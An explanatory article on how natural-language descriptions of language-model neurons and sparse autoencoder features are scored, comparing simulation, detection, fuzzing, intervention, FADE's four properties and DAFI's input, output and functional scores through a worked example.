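# Evaluating feature descriptions on several dimensions

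## What a feature description is and how it has been scored

A feature description is a short account, in ordinary language, of what one internal part of a language model responds to. One example is "Farming and agriculture", from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up the parts of various models. Other descriptions on the same page are much longer, and one takes three sentences to describe how academic and technical writers use the word "trend". A single model can have millions of such parts, too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another grade them. They call this automated interpretability, where interpretability means trying to understand neural networks by examining what goes on inside them.

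Feature descriptions have usually been graded with a single number. What that number can show depends on what a feature is.

### Features, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that it updates layer by layer. A feature is any unit inside the model whose activation can be measured. It activates on a token when its value there is well above its usual level, which for many features is zero. Some authors, including Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, instead use "feature" for properties of the text itself, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. "Concept" is a clearer name for those properties.

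The simplest kind of feature is a neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, each layer contains a block called an MLP. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses "neuron" only for the numbers in this block right after it applies its nonlinear function. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model that early work on descriptions focused on, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all.

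Some neurons respond to a single concept, but this seems to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A layer with a thousand dimensions has room for at most a thousand directions at right angles, so representing more concepts than that forces some directions to overlap. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of the overlapping ones as well. If each concept appears only rarely, the overlapping concepts are usually absent, and the network can filter out the remaining interference. The toy models in the 2022 paper, small networks trained on synthetic data, do store more concepts than they have dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that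 polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when a network keeps its concepts at right angles but the directions do not line up with individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the packing. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, several times wider than the layer it reads, that learns to reproduce the original model's activations while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. In Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 units are active at once, and one of the SAEs has 131,000 in total. Each hidden unit corresponds to a direction in the original model's activations, and these directions are the other main kind of feature that people describe. Paulo and colleagues call them "potentially more monosemantic than neurons", that is, closer to one concept each.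 But a feature may still mix several concepts, and an SAE can also split one concept across several features.

### From top-activating text to a description

The standard procedure uses three language models. The subject model contains the features to be described. The explainer model writes the descriptions, and the judge model tests them, either by rating text against a description or by generating text from it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, with GPT-2 XL as the subject and GPT-4 as both explainer and judge.

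Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe how this worked in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the subject model's training data through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with an activation value beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. Writing descriptions from top-activating text is still the common method, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call it MaxAct in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

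The choice of excerpts strongly affects the description. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature. When all 40 come from the top of the activation range, the descriptions are concise and specific but miss much of the text on which the feature activates more weakly. When the excerpts come evenly from the whole range, the descriptions cover more, but some are so broad that a reader learns very little from them. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature SAE never activated, so the explainer model had no excerpts from which to describe them.

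### The scores that became standard

Simulation was the first scoring method. Bills and colleagues gave the judge model a description and new text, without the activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing.

OpenAI's summary page for the paper reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored badly, and that over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8 but most of those neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues tried five prompt formats with GPT-4 as the explainer on a random sample of GPT-2 XL neurons, and the average score was about 0.12 with each format.

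Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mix of top-activating and random text. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) mention another reason in their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and the mixed score indicates how well the method would do without that problem. However, the mix makes the score lenient towards descriptions that cover only a neuron's strongest concept.

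Paulo and colleagues wanted scores that took less compute. They also saw a different purpose for descriptions, which was to distinguish text that activates the feature from text that does not. In detection, the judge model reads the description and a set of whole passages, then picks the passages on which it expects the feature to activate. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge model decides whether those tokens really activate the feature. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

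Neuronpedia computes its fuzzing score as

score = (TP/P + TN/N) / 2

Here P is the number of examples in which the feature was active, and TP is the number of those the judge model got right. N and TN are the same counts for examples in which the feature was not active. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The site uses 10 excerpts from each of 10 bands of activation strength, plus 100 non-activating excerpts with randomly marked tokens.

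Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge model costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

Intervention scoring, which also comes from Paulo and colleagues, concerns what a feature does. It relies on steering, which means setting a feature's activation to a chosen value while the subject model generates text. The score is the average of

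log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)

where p is the probability that the judge model gives to the description after reading the text. A strong enough push can make a model repeat the same few words, and that is trivially easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal steering strength. They measure strength by how far steering shifts the subject model's next-token probabilities (the average KL divergence). One of the features that led them to this score makes the model write words to do with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6, not far above guessing.

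These scores are still in wide use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers evaluate SAE features, and three of the four scores it studied were simulation, detection and fuzzing.

### Input-side and output-side tests

Simulation, detection and fuzzing are input-side tests, which check whether a description is right about which text activates the feature. Intervention scoring is an output-side test, which checks whether a description is right about how changing the feature alters what the model writes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction between its observational and intervention modes. In the observational mode, a description means that a neuron activates on all and only the text that refers to some concept. In the intervention mode, the same description means that the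 neuron is a causal link through which the concept affects the model's behaviour.

A description can be accurate about what activates a feature but not about how the feature affects the model's output, or the reverse. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a running count of sentences, and a description drawn only from input text fits both. Bills and colleagues did have a check that involved the model's output, called ablation scoring, in which they replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's predictions changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations instead. Even ablation scoring tests only whether the simulated activations are good enough to stand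 in for the real ones, so a description could pass without saying what the neuron does.

### Four faults and one number

A single score for a feature description leaves out information. Suppose, for example, that an SAE feature activates on two unrelated things, bowed string instruments and citrus fruit, and that steering it upwards makes the model write about auctions and prices.

In this example, a detection test uses 200 passages and a judge model that never makes a mistake. The feature activates on 100 passages, of which 60 are about string instruments (40 of them about violins) and 40 are about citrus fruit (20 of them about lemons). It does not activate on the other 100, of which 40 are near misses about pianos, trumpets, apples or bananas and 60 have nothing to do with music or fruit.

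| Description | Fault | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Musical instruments and fruit" | Too broad | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.80 |
| "Violins and lemons" | Too narrow | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.80 |
| "Bowed string instruments" | Covers one concept of two | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.80 |
| "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" | Right about inputs, wrong about the effect | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |

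The too-broad, too-narrow and one-concept descriptions all score 0.80, but each needs a different repair. The wording should be tighter in "Musical instruments and fruit" and looser in "Violins and lemons". "Bowed string instruments" describes one concept correctly, but loosening the wording won't make it cover lemons. Whoever uses that description needs to know that the feature is polysemantic.

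Reporting the two halves of the score separately would show the problem with the broad description, but it would not distinguish the narrow description from the one-concept description, since both accept 60 passages and reject 100. These two differ in what their 40 missed passages are about. "Violins and lemons" misses passages about violas, cellos and oranges, which are closely related to what it covers, while the passages that "Bowed string instruments" misses are all about fruit.

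The score also depends on the comparison text. If the 100 non-activating passages were chosen at random from the web, perhaps two of them would mention an instrument or a fruit. "Musical instruments and fruit" would then score 0.99, well ahead of the other two descriptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work on detection and fuzzing, acknowledged in a 2024 post that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. The post gives a real example, a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A judge model given only the description "stop" could mark the word wherever it occurs and still get a high simulation score.

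The description "bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" is a difficult case because it gets a perfect score on input-side tests. Someone who steers the feature to get more text about violins will get text about auctions instead, and input-side tests cannot detect this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a real feature with a similar mismatch. It activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, but it pushes the model towards the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

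Adding an output-side test to the same grade does not solve the problem. "Auctions and prices" would do well on intervention scoring and get 0.5 on detection, while "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" would do the reverse. An average could easily give both the same score, and a reader would not know which description to use for finding text and which for steering. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) instead scores each description separately on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

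## Deciding which properties to measure

Before running any tests, an evaluator has to decide what a good description should get right. Researchers have made four main proposals since 2023, and each separates what activates a feature from how the feature affects the output. The proposals differ mainly in how finely they divide the input side, and the most recent also tests how the input side connects to the output side.

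### Observation and intervention

Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues made the earliest of these proposals in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a few months after OpenAI released its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They wanted to distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses. A neuron might activate whenever the text mentions a year, even though nothing later in the model depends on that neuron. Editing it would then not change how the model handles years.

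They tested 300 neurons, randomly chosen from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6% of the OpenAI descriptions. In the observational mode, a description can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may fail to activate on text that fits the description, like the "days of the week" neuron that activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It may also activate on text that the description doesn't cover.

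Huang and colleagues tested whether text that fits a description activates the neuron by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases for each description and write each one into a sentence. To test the reverse, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. On average, only 64% of the text that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions did contain information about their own neurons, but Huang and colleagues thought it would be risky to depend on them.

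The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation. Random excerpts are also a weak test of precision. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001", random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the description can still get a perfect simulation score. If the test sentences were written from the description instead, about half would contain "2001".

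The intervention mode needs a prompt whose answer depends on the concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The evaluator also runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and copies the neuron's activation from that run into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now complete the 2023 prompt with 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests like this for a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered 27% of the OpenAI descriptions. They ranked the neurons by simulation score and swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones together. On most tasks this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping the neurons for numbers worked better than swapping random ones, but much worse than swapping neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept. The researchers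 found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

That result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit a model, but the descriptions may not be the cause. If the model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one neuron would fail this test. Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons were the right thing to describe.

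### A pair of tests for any description

A practical drawback of the intervention mode is that somebody has to invent a task for each concept. A task about capital cities is useless for a neuron that responds to verbs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested inputs and outputs separately, but their tests work for any description, and they applied them to SAE features as well as neurons. In their input-based test, a language model writes some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not, and the description passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. In their output-based test, a judge model sees three sets of text, one written while steering the feature and two written while steering other random features, and has to pick the set that matches the description.

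The results suggest that the two tests measure different things. Descriptions written from top-activating text generally did better on the input-based test, and descriptions written from tokens the feature promotes did better on the output-based test, often by a wide margin.

But the input-based test is lenient. For the earlier feature that activates on bowed string instruments and citrus fruit, the descriptions "Musical instruments and fruit", "Violins and lemons" and "Bowed string instruments" would probably all pass, because text matching any of them activates the feature more on average than unrelated text does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify what a feature does.

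### Dividing the input side

FADE, also from 2025, has one output-side property, faithfulness, and three input-side properties:

- Clarity is how well text written from the description activates the feature, compared with ordinary text.
- Responsiveness is how far ordinary text that matches the description activates the feature more than text that does not.
- Purity is how far the feature's strongest activations are confined to matching text.

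Puri and colleagues measured several input-side properties because people often produce descriptions by optimising one score, and a description that does well on that score may do badly on others. They evaluated Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce, a research lab, had trained its explainer model on descriptions with high simulation scores, and many of the descriptions had low purity. Among the 10% with the best simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were slightly better than in the full set, but purity was worse.

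Puri and colleagues also changed the comparison text, the sentences that should not activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write these sentences. A model told to avoid a concept may write unnatural ones, so Puri and colleagues take theirs from ordinary text.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives further evidence that one input-side test is often too few. It puts 18 metrics through two sanity checks, both of which start from a correct set of labels marking the inputs that contain a concept. The first check removes half of the labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The second doubles the number of labels at random, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable metric's score should drop in both checks.

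Only five metrics passed both checks. People judging descriptions by eye often check whether the top-activating examples fit, but this method never penalised the extra labels. OpenAI's mix of top-activating and random text had the same weakness, consistent with what Huang and colleagues had found. Tests that use only generated text instead favour narrow descriptions, because the generated examples never include the activating text that the description leaves out. Clarity alone would have this problem, so it needs to be paired with a test on ordinary text.

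Several scores are still useful when a single metric, such as F1, passes both checks. In the string-and-citrus example, F1 would be 0.83 for "Musical instruments and fruit" and 0.75 for both "Violins and lemons" and "Bowed string instruments". F1 penalises all three, but like the detection score it doesn't show which fault each one has. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a description that covers one concept of a polysemantic feature as too narrow, and a metric can pass their checks without distinguishing a missing concept from one described too narrowly.

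### Testing the link between the two sides

The newest proposal is part of DAFI, an AI agent that writes and revises descriptions of SAE features. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replace a single description of both input and output with an input description, an output description and a functional description of how the two connect. Their example is a feature that activates on words like "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Either concept alone would be a misleading description. The functional description is that the feature responds to cats by making affectionate language more likely.

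Each description gets its own score. The input score combines how often the feature activates on text written from the input description with how often it stays inactive on near misses. The output score compares the output description with the tokens that steering makes more or less likely. For the functional score, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed connection.

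The near misses make the input score stricter than a comparison with neutral sentences. They would show that "Violins and lemons" is too narrow, because a passage about violas is a natural near miss and would activate the feature. But near misses are chosen to be close in meaning to the description, so an evaluator testing "Bowed string instruments" would try guitars and trumpets and have no reason to try oranges. The input score could therefore be high for a description that leaves out half of what the feature responds to. FADE's purity uses ordinary text, so it can detect the feature's response to fruit.

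| Proposal | Test | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Observational, precision | Does text that fits the description activate the neuron? | Generated text |
| | Observational, recall | Does text that activates the neuron fit the description? | Ordinary text |
| | Intervention | Does the neuron carry the concept through to the model's answer? | Steering, with an activation copied from another prompt |
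| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Input-based | Does text written to fit activate the feature more than text written not to? | Generated text |
| | Output-based | Can a judge model recognise the steered text from the description? | Steering |
| Puri and colleagues (FADE) | Clarity | Can a model write activating text from the description? | Generated text, compared with ordinary text |
| | Responsiveness | Does matching text activate the feature more than other text? | Ordinary text |
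| | Purity | Do the strongest activations occur only on matching text? | Ordinary text |
| | Faithfulness | Does steering make the model write matching text? | Steering |
| Liu and colleagues (DAFI) | Input | Does fitting text activate the feature, and do near misses fail to? | Generated text |
| | Output | Does the description cover the tokens that the feature promotes? | Steering, measured on next-token scores |
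| | Functional | Does the evidence support a link between inputs and outputs? | Activating text and steering |

### The same words for different tests

These proposals use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a description faithful if it passes either an input-side or an output-side test. FADE uses the term only for its output-side score. Oikarinen and colleagues use it for how well a description fits a neuron, and consider only inputs. So a claim that some method gives "more faithful" descriptions could refer to inputs, outputs or both.

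"Precision" is worse because two of its meanings are the reverse of each other. For Huang and colleagues, precision is the share of matching text that activates the neuron. In FADE's purity score, it is the share of strongly activating text that matches the description, which Huang and colleagues call recall. In the earlier example, the description "Musical instruments and fruit" matches 140 passages, and 100 of them activate the feature, so its precision is 0.71 in Huang's sense. All 100 activating passages match the description, so its precision is 1 in FADE's sense.

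The meanings of FADE's terms have also shifted as other researchers adopted them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses FADE for all of its evaluations, but it defines responsiveness as a comparison between generated text and randomly sampled text, which is how FADE defines clarity. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines clarity as whether a description is "specific and unambiguous" and doesn't mention generating text. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) stays closer to FADE's definitions and also reports detection scores. Readers should check what each paper computed before comparing published figures by name.

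### What FADE assumes

FADE relies on four assumptions, which Puri and colleagues describe as simplifications that won't always hold.

FADE assumes that a concept is either present in a text or absent from it, so it can grade a feature as a classifier for its concept. But the judge model rates text on a three-point scale, and FADE discards the middle rating, "vaguely or partially expressed". When GPT-4o rated text against Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, it gave the middle rating 24,766 times and the top rating 19,716 times. FADE would therefore discard more than half of the text that showed any sign of the concept.

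The wording of descriptions is probably part of the cause. Over 30% of the OpenAI descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. FADE can also discard text that matters. A judge model might well rate a passage about violas as partly expressing "Violins and lemons". FADE would then drop the passage, although it is evidence that the description is too narrow.

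The framework also depends on concepts being rare in ordinary text, but not so rare that a large dataset has no examples. Puri and colleagues had split their dataset into single sentences, which removed the line breaks, so features that respond to line breaks had nothing to activate on. One such feature was described as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Other concepts are too common. One description in the FADE paper is about the word "is", which would appear throughout the comparison text for clarity, so the clarity score could be low even if the description were right.

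Another assumption is that a feature activates much more strongly on its concept than on anything else. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, as long as the description lists them all, but such a description can be hard to write. Neuron 5183 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on names such as "Bernstein" and "Brittney", on the word "is" in certain contexts, and on some patterns in code. Transluce's description covers only names like "Bryson" and "Brianna". It has a simulation score of 0.77 and does well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity is close to zero. The description that Puri and colleagues generated covers only "is", and has higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness.

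Finally, FADE assumes that changing a feature's activation has a predictable effect on how much the model writes about the concept. This assumption mostly fails for single neurons. Average faithfulness was between 0.009 and 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the four layers of Gemma-2-2b that Puri and colleagues tested. It was still low, at about 0.17, for SAE features from the same model. Huang and colleagues also could not change the model's behaviour by swapping one neuron, so a faithfulness score near zero for a neuron is little evidence about whether its description is good.

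### Are the four properties necessary and sufficient?

Puri and colleagues consider their four properties "necessary and sufficient" for assessing how well a description fits a feature. They argue that each property is necessary, but not that the four together are sufficient.

There is decent evidence that each property adds information that the others don't. One SAE feature has a description about the token "self" in object-oriented programming, with a responsiveness of 0.93, a purity of 0.81 and low clarity. The feature activates on only some uses of "self", so the description is specific enough to recognise most of the activating text but too vague to produce more of it. Neuron 5183 has low purity despite high clarity and responsiveness. Faithfulness can differ from the other three properties when the descriptions are just lists of the words that a feature most promotes. In one comparison,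 these lists had the highest average faithfulness, at 0.29 compared with 0.21 for descriptions written from top-activating text, but their clarity was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57.

Clarity is useful even to someone who only wants to recognise activating text. Responsiveness and purity use ordinary text from a dataset, which may lack the concept. For example, a model given a correct description could write text with line breaks even if the dataset had none.

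Which of the four properties an evaluator needs to measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a feature to steer with should check faithfulness first, but someone searching a corpus for examples of a concept can ignore it. FADE's default settings don't suit steering very well, because they skip the faithfulness test unless clarity and responsiveness both reach 0.5. They would therefore skip it for "Auctions and prices", which is right about the effect of the string-and-citrus feature but wrong about its inputs, even though faithfulness is the only test that description could pass.

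The claim of sufficiency is much weaker. Puri and colleagues admit that faithfulness handles inhibitory neurons badly because it measures only increases in text about the concept. If a concept is already rare, a neuron that suppresses it hardly changes how often it appears.

FADE also has no output-side equivalent of purity. If steering a feature upwards makes the model write about both violins and auctions in the same passages, the description "violins" could still get a perfect faithfulness score, because every continuation contains the concept and FADE deducts nothing for the auctions. DAFI's output score would be lower, since it measures how much of the total increase in token scores the description accounts for. FADE also doesn't check whether a description distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

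FADE also does not measure how a feature's inputs relate to its effects. Liu and colleagues found 215 SAE features for which both the input and the output description passed, and in 70.7% of them the two descriptions had different meanings. Most of these pairs had a recognisable connection, such as tourism and the names of holiday destinations. The descriptions of 7% of the 215 features had no established connection. One feature activates on "progress" and related words and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

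These percentages are approximate because a language model helped to classify the pairs, and two researchers who labelled a separate sample of 40 features by hand agreed only 70% of the time. The "progress" feature still suggests that four scores may not be enough, because an evaluator could describe both of its sides correctly without knowing what it is for. A functional score would reveal that gap, which matters most to people who want to explain how the model works and much less to those who only want to find text or steer the model.

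## Testing whether text written from the description activates the feature

If a description is right about what activates a feature, someone who has read only the description should be able to write text that activates the feature. FADE's clarity score tests this by comparing the feature's activations on text written from the description with its activations on ordinary text.

### How FADE computes clarity

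Puri and colleagues tell the judge model that it is building a database of sequences that best represent a concept, and give it the feature's description as the concept. They ask for sequences that vary in style, tone, length and structure. Each sequence must relate to the concept but doesn't have to name it. For "German language", for example, the judge model could write a few German sentences. Puri and colleagues send this prompt 15 times for each feature and delete duplicate sequences. Earlier tests of this kind typically used 5 to 20 examples, often with a rigid sentence structure, which made them less useful for abstract concepts.

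The control text is the whole evaluation dataset, about 5.4 million sentences from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, code and other text. Such a large control set is practical because the subject model reads it only once, and the evaluator stores every feature's activations from that pass. After that, testing a new description only requires generating text from it and running the subject model on that text.

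Each sentence gets one activation value. For the other input-side scores, FADE uses the largest absolute activation on any token in the sentence, and clarity presumably works the same way. The score is then

clarity = | 2 × W / (C × N) − 1 |

where C is the number of generated sentences, N is the number of control sentences, and W is the number of pairs in which the generated sentence activates the feature more than the control sentence does. W / (C × N) is therefore the probability that a random generated sentence beats a random control sentence. If the description has nothing to do with the feature, this probability should be about 0.5 and the score about 0. If every generated sentence beats every control sentence, the score is 1. This is the absolute Gini coefficient. It shares its name with the measure of income inequality, but here it measures how well the activations separate two groups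 of text.

The absolute value is probably meant to account for neurons that represent a concept by activating below their usual level. For such a neuron, the generated sentences would produce the lower activation in almost every comparison, and the expression inside the bars would be close to −1. Puri and colleagues criticise earlier input-side tests for ignoring these neurons.

### Why the control sentences are not generated

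Puri and colleagues avoid generated controls because telling a model to leave out a concept may itself influence the text and make it unnatural. Using ordinary sentences as controls also shows how the feature behaves on the kind of text the subject model usually processes.

Some control sentences will contain the concept by chance, but this lowers clarity only slightly if the concept is rare. Suppose that 1% of the control sentences contain it and activate the feature as strongly as the generated sentences do. A generated sentence would activate the feature more strongly than the other 99% and about half of that 1%, so clarity would be 0.99. If half of the control sentences contained the concept, clarity would fall to 0.50.

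The disadvantage is that the two groups differ in more than the concept. One language model writes all the generated sentences, while the Pile has a lot of legal, medical and technical writing. A neuron that responds more to everyday English than to court opinions could get a fairly good clarity score with almost any description of an everyday topic.

### Features that stay at zero

How the formula treats ties matters a lot for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most text, but hardly matters for neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly equal.

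Suppose the judge model writes ten sentences and two of them activate an SAE feature, while all 100 control sentences leave it at zero. Pairing each generated sentence with each control gives 1,000 pairs. The generated sentence wins 200 of them and ties the other 800. This kind of statistic usually counts a tie as half a win, which gives (200 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.6 and a clarity of 0.20. That seems reasonable for a description that works one time in five.

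However, the formula in the paper counts only outright wins, so ties have the same effect as losses. The fraction is then 200 / 1,000 = 0.2, the expression inside the absolute value is −0.6, and clarity is 0.60. If none of the ten sentences activated the feature, clarity would be 1.00, a perfect score, even though the description had failed completely.

| Generated sentences that activate the feature | Clarity with ties as half a win | Clarity by the printed formula |
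|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The FADE preprint has no rule for ties in its main text or appendix. It also misuses a symbol in the denominator. The symbol normally means the number of non-zero values, which would be zero for the control sentences in this example, so here it must mean the total number of sentences.

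The published results suggest that the software treats ties sensibly. Puri and colleagues found a group of SAE features with low clarity because their descriptions were too imprecise to produce strongly activating text. If the software followed the printed formula, many of those features would have had high clarity. Anyone using the FADE package can check this by scoring a rarely active SAE feature against an unrelated description, which should give a clarity near 0. The check is also worthwhile for researchers who write their own version, as *Semantic Regexes* did.

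### Neurons score higher than SAE features

Descriptions of SAE features had lower clarity than descriptions of neurons, even though SAE features are supposed to be easier to describe. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, average clarity was 0.57 for SAE features and 0.67 for neurons. The SAE features did better on responsiveness (0.78 compared with 0.74) and purity (0.69 compared with 0.61).

Puri and colleagues think this is because SAE features often respond to something very specific, so a slightly inaccurate description is not good enough to write from. One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". A judge model given only that word will mostly write about clothing, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are still high because "belt" is close enough to recognise the right sentences in ordinary text. For another feature, Puri and colleagues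 compared several descriptions involving trouble. They attribute the higher clarity of one description to its mention of "into trouble", the expression that activates the feature most.

Clarity was also lower for larger SAEs. Puri and colleagues compared an SAE with about 16,000 features to one with about 65,000. The average clarity of their own descriptions was 0.46 for the larger SAE, down from 0.57 for the smaller one, and that of Neuronpedia's descriptions was 0.29, down from 0.43. Responsiveness and purity fell by much less. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words.

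Clarity also depends on which model writes the descriptions. The average was 0.61 with GPT-4o as the explainer and 0.39 with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

### Neutral sentences as controls

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pass-or-fail test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences meant to activate the feature and five neutral ones as controls. The evaluator takes the highest activation on any token in each sentence, because a feature may respond to only one word, and compares the means of the two groups.

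Since one model writes both groups, they are likely to be similar in style, so a neuron that responds to a language model's prose whatever its topic has less of an advantage than it does in FADE. But the neutral sentences only have to be about something else, so the activating sentences can easily produce higher activations. If one of the five activating sentences activates an SAE feature weakly and the other nine sentences leave it at zero, the description passes, just as it would if all five activated it strongly.

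A single sentence can also strongly affect a mean. Suppose four of the five activating sentences reach an activation of 2 and the fifth stays at 0, while one neutral sentence reaches 9 and the other four stay at 0. The activating sentences then have a mean of 1.6 and the neutral ones 1.8, so the description fails. The Gini coefficient for the same ten sentences, counting ties as half a win, is 0.44, which is mediocre but clearly above zero.

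A neuron unrelated to its description should still pass about half the time, since one of the two means has to be larger. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions written from top-activating text passed. Descriptions written only from the tokens that each neuron promotes passed 71.2% of the time, only about 21 points above chance. The baseline is much lower for SAE features, because a feature unrelated to its description will usually stay at zero on all ten sentences and fail. Comparing the pass rates of neurons and SAE features would therefore be misleading.

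### Near misses as controls

Alongside prompts that should activate the feature, DAFI uses near misses, which Liu and colleagues call boundary prompts. They compute two rates:

activation coverage = share of the activating prompts on which the feature's activation is above τ

boundary rejection = share of the boundary prompts on which it is at or below τ

τ is an activation threshold that DAFI computes for each description. Both rates must reach 0.8 for the description to pass, and DAFI reports their harmonic mean as the input score.

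The string-and-citrus feature from earlier shows what the different controls can detect. Suppose that the judge model writes ten sentences of each kind for each description, and that ordinary and neutral sentences all leave the feature at zero. For "Musical instruments and fruit", four of the ten sentences that should activate the feature happen to be about bowed strings or citrus. For "Violins and lemons", six of the ten near misses are about things like violas and limes, which activate the feature. The scores would be:

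| Description | Clarity | Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Musical instruments and fruit" | 0.40 | Pass | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "Violins and lemons" | 1.00 | Pass | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "Bowed string instruments" | 1.00 | Pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Bowed string instruments and citrus fruit" | 1.00 | Pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Clarity is low for the description that is too broad, because the judge model writes some sentences about trumpets and bananas, which do not activate the feature. Clarity is perfect for the description that is too narrow, and only the near misses show that it is too narrow. None of the tests distinguishes "Bowed string instruments" from the full description, because the generated text never mentions citrus fruit.

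A near-miss test is only as hard as the examples the language model writes, and vague descriptions such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" have no clear boundary to test.

DAFI's published scores also come from descriptions that an agent revised for up to ten rounds, using these scores as feedback. When the agent started from Neuronpedia's activating examples, the average input score rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. Some of that is real improvement, but comparing 91.4% with the score of a description not tuned to the test would be unfair.

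### How a flawed description can get high clarity

Puri and colleagues point out that high clarity doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to only one concept or has any causal effect on the model's output. A description can also score well without naming the right concept.

A description can score high on clarity and still miss what activates the feature strongly, because the Gini coefficient depends only on which activation is larger, not on how much larger. Suppose an SAE feature reaches an activation of 50 on its strongest text and is above zero on one sentence in 200. If every generated sentence activates it at 0.1, each one still has a higher activation than at least 99.5% of the control sentences, and clarity is at least 0.99. The description may be about some minor association of the feature.

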